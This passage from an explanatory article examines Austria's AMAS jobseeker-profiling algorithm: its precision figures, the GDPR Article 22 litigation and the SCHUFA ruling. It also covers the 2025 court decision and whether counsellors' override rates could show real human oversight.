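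Counsellors also had no way of knowing which predictions were wrong. Synthesis published only the model's precision, the share of people placed in a group who turned out to belong there. For the low group, this was 81 to 91 per cent. Precision doesn't show how many people the model wrongly left out of a group. Suppose 30 of 100 jobseekers have high prospects. One model puts 30 people in the high group and is right about 24 of them, so it misses six. Another puts only ten people there and is right about eight, so it misses 22. Both have a precision of 80 per cent, but the first classifies 88 of the 100 people correctly and the second only 76.

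According to the published figures, between 9 and 19 of every 100 people the model placed in the low group did better than predicted. This gives some idea of how many errors there were to correct. Counsellors could not have identified all of these people, because some find work through luck that nobody could foresee. But if counsellors had changed almost none of these classifications, they would have caught very few of the errors the AMS was relying on them to fix.

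This argument about counsellors is a forecast. The researchers analysed eight main documents but did not interview counsellors or jobseekers, because the AMS had not yet settled how the system would work in practice. Their evidence that counsellors might merely approve the computer's results came from Poland. The later studies from Portugal and Sweden suggest this outcome isn't inevitable, since counsellors there departed from the model's output much more often.

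The Austrian Academy of Sciences and the Technical University of Vienna analysed AMAS for the Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, and concluded that it had far-reaching consequences for jobseekers and AMS staff. Allhutter (2021) summarises the 120-page report in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* ("An algorithm for unemployment") and calls for enough transparency to let outsiders evaluate such systems. The rate at which counsellors overrode the scores would have been an obvious place to start, but it would have needed careful interpretation, since PPC Land describes the trial as voluntary and counsellors may treat a tool differently once they have to use it.

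### Article 22 and the ban

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a general ban, so it applies even if nobody complains.

An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it and protects the person's rights. That protection must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

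The data protection authority opened its review of AMAS in March 2020 and issued the ban that August. The AMS had planned to make the system compulsory for counsellors from 1 January 2021. The ban was to take effect that day unless a suitable legal basis existed by then.

According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, the authority had two main objections. The first was that profiling created new information about a person, so the law had to authorise it expressly. The second concerned Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors. But it argued that these guidelines did not bind the AMS, that nobody outside could review whether staff followed them, and that a counsellor might simply adopt the computer's result in individual cases.

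The AMS appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, a lower court, and won in December 2020. The court held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human involvement. The guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, and the AMS had trained them not to accept results unquestioningly. The authority had warned that counsellors would adopt scores routinely because interviews had become shorter. The court declined to examine this, saying that whether the AMS prevented misuse was a separate question from whether the processing was lawful.

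This reasoning did not address the most important practical question. If a counsellor has five minutes and accepts every score, it makes little difference to the jobseeker whether a lawyer calls that an automated decision or the misuse of a support tool.

### A credit score changes the case

The authority appealed in turn. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the Court of Justice to decide a German case about SCHUFA, an agency that calculates credit scores and passes them to banks. The banks made the final decision on each loan, but a poor score led them to refuse a consumer's application in almost every case.

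On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank's action depends decisively on it. Otherwise people could lose their protection, because the agency could say it had only prepared a number and the bank could say a person had made the decision. The bank also couldn't explain the score, because it usually doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

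Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this to AMAS and overturned the 2020 ruling. It held that the counsellor's final say did not settle the matter, since the bank in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. Training and guidelines might show that counsellors did not rely exclusively on the computer, but they did not rule out that its result was decisive for which group a person was placed in.

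The lower court had not established what else counsellors considered, how much weight they gave it, or how the AMS meant them to use the result. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back and required an oral hearing.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected the authority's first objection, finding that employment law described the AMS's tasks, and the data it could use for them, clearly enough to permit ordinary processing. But the court found nothing in that law that would permit an automated decision under Article 22. Unless the AMS could find permission elsewhere, the legality of AMAS depended on whether counsellors really made the decisions.

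According to the judgment, the AMS must draw up a support plan for each unemployed person, but nobody has a legal claim to a particular plan or to the measures in it. Jobseekers would therefore have depended heavily on the counsellor. If Ewa's counsellor had left her in the low group, Ewa could have recorded her disagreement and complained to the AMS, but she could not have sued for a place on the nursing course.

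### What persuaded the court in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the AMS. The account of its reasoning below relies on PPC Land, which quotes several passages from the judgment.

The court concluded that counsellors' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive". Counsellors always spoke to jobseekers before assessing their prospects, and they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value when their own assessment differed.

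| Safeguard the court relied on | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|
| Training in factors the model left out, such as motivation, housing and debts | Changes in cases where these factors mattered |
| Explanations of the classification, and plausibility checks on request | Counsellors asking for checks and acting on the answers |
| Corrections that the software could not overwrite | A log of corrections that remained after the next calculation |
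| Monitoring of how often counsellors made changes | Managers stepping in when someone never made any |
| An ombudsman in each office for complaints | Complaints that led to a different group |

The safeguards in the left-hand column address much of what the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had asked. They describe what counsellors had to consider besides the score and how they were to use it. PPC Land's report contains none of the evidence in the right-hand column. It gives no figures for changes, plausibility checks or successful complaints, and no findings on how long interviews lasted.

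The authority had submitted expert reports suggesting that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court replied that nothing indicated counsellors would treat AMAS as decisive despite the clear guidelines and controls. That argument is weak if nobody had checked how counsellors used the scores. But the authority had only general research, and nothing that showed AMS counsellors accepting scores without thinking. The system had also never gone into compulsory use, so the court could hardly have demanded national override statistics.

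The trial could have supplied some evidence. If the AMS was already monitoring changes then, it must have known roughly how often counsellors made them. But it deleted its AMAS data in autumn 2020 because the ban also covered storage. The deletion may have destroyed the best evidence on whether counsellors decided for themselves, three years before the highest court asked about it.

### After the ruling

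The AMS has not restarted AMAS. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that too much time had passed and that one would now probably use AI instead of the old regression. He put the value of the lost work at around 2.5 million euros. Eurofound wrote that the ruling supported the "continued use" of AMAS, but the system was not in use by then.

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still file an extraordinary one. There is no public sign that it did. Datenschutzbehörde's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the authority's annual activity report, does not include the AMAS ruling or an appeal among its selected court decisions.

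A successor would also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An AI tool that helped decide which jobseekers could take a course would probably fall under the earlier date. The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, which the Austrian court addressed mainly by pointing to training and controls.

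### Would the court's test reveal a system that nobody overrides?

Poland had several of the safeguards the Austrian court relied on, including interviews with every jobseeker, the authority to change a result, written guidance and a record of changes. Yet counsellors changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles in the first six months.

Poland's system would still have failed parts of the Austrian test, because the scoring was secret and jobseekers could not appeal. A court could have found both failings in the rules. But if it looked only at counsellors' formal authority, instructions and training, it could not have distinguished the Polish system from one in which counsellors often used their power to override the scores.

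Monitoring is the safeguard most likely to reveal the problem, provided managers know how many changes to expect. Suppose an AMS counsellor has handled 50 cases without making a change. If an attentive counsellor would change 10 per cent of cases, the probability of this happening by chance is $0.9^{50}$, or about 1 in 200, and a manager should ask questions. If an attentive counsellor would change only 2 per cent, the probability is $0.98^{50}$, or more than 1 in 3, and the lack of changes is little evidence of inattention. PPC Land's report does not mention an expected rate. Monitoring can also discourage changes, as the on-screen warning about recorded changes probably did in Poland.

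An override rate alone would not settle the legal question either. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof asked whether the score was decisive, which depends on what happened when counsellors disagreed with it. To find out, the AMS could have asked counsellors to record their own classification before they saw the model's. Suppose they then override the model in 2 per cent of all cases, and only where they had disagreed beforehand. If they initially disagreed in 20 per cent of cases, the model's classification stands in 90 per cent of the disagreements. If they initially disagreed in only 2.5 per cent, it stands in 20 per cent. The first result looks much like the SCHUFA case, where the bank could decide for itself but almost always followed a poor score. In the second, counsellors mostly kept to their own view when it differed from the model's, and the override rate is low because they rarely disagreed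 with it.

The AMS may have had some of the data for this comparison, since the conclusion that counsellors were more negative than the model must have come from comparing their assessments. The experiment in Fribourg shows that an employment service can collect such judgements during ordinary work. The result would still need interpreting, because a counsellor who adopts the model's answer may have learned something from it. But Article 22 is about who makes the decision, and even a correct score can be decisive.

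This also means a system can pass the legal test and still serve jobseekers badly. The Austrian court counted explanations in favour of the AMS, but in Portugal explanations made some of the counsellors' decisions less accurate. The court also valued the duty to deviate, but in Sweden jobseekers found work less often when counsellors departed from the recommendation. An employment service that wanted to prove its counsellors' independence could push them to make more changes, some of which would put people in the wrong group.
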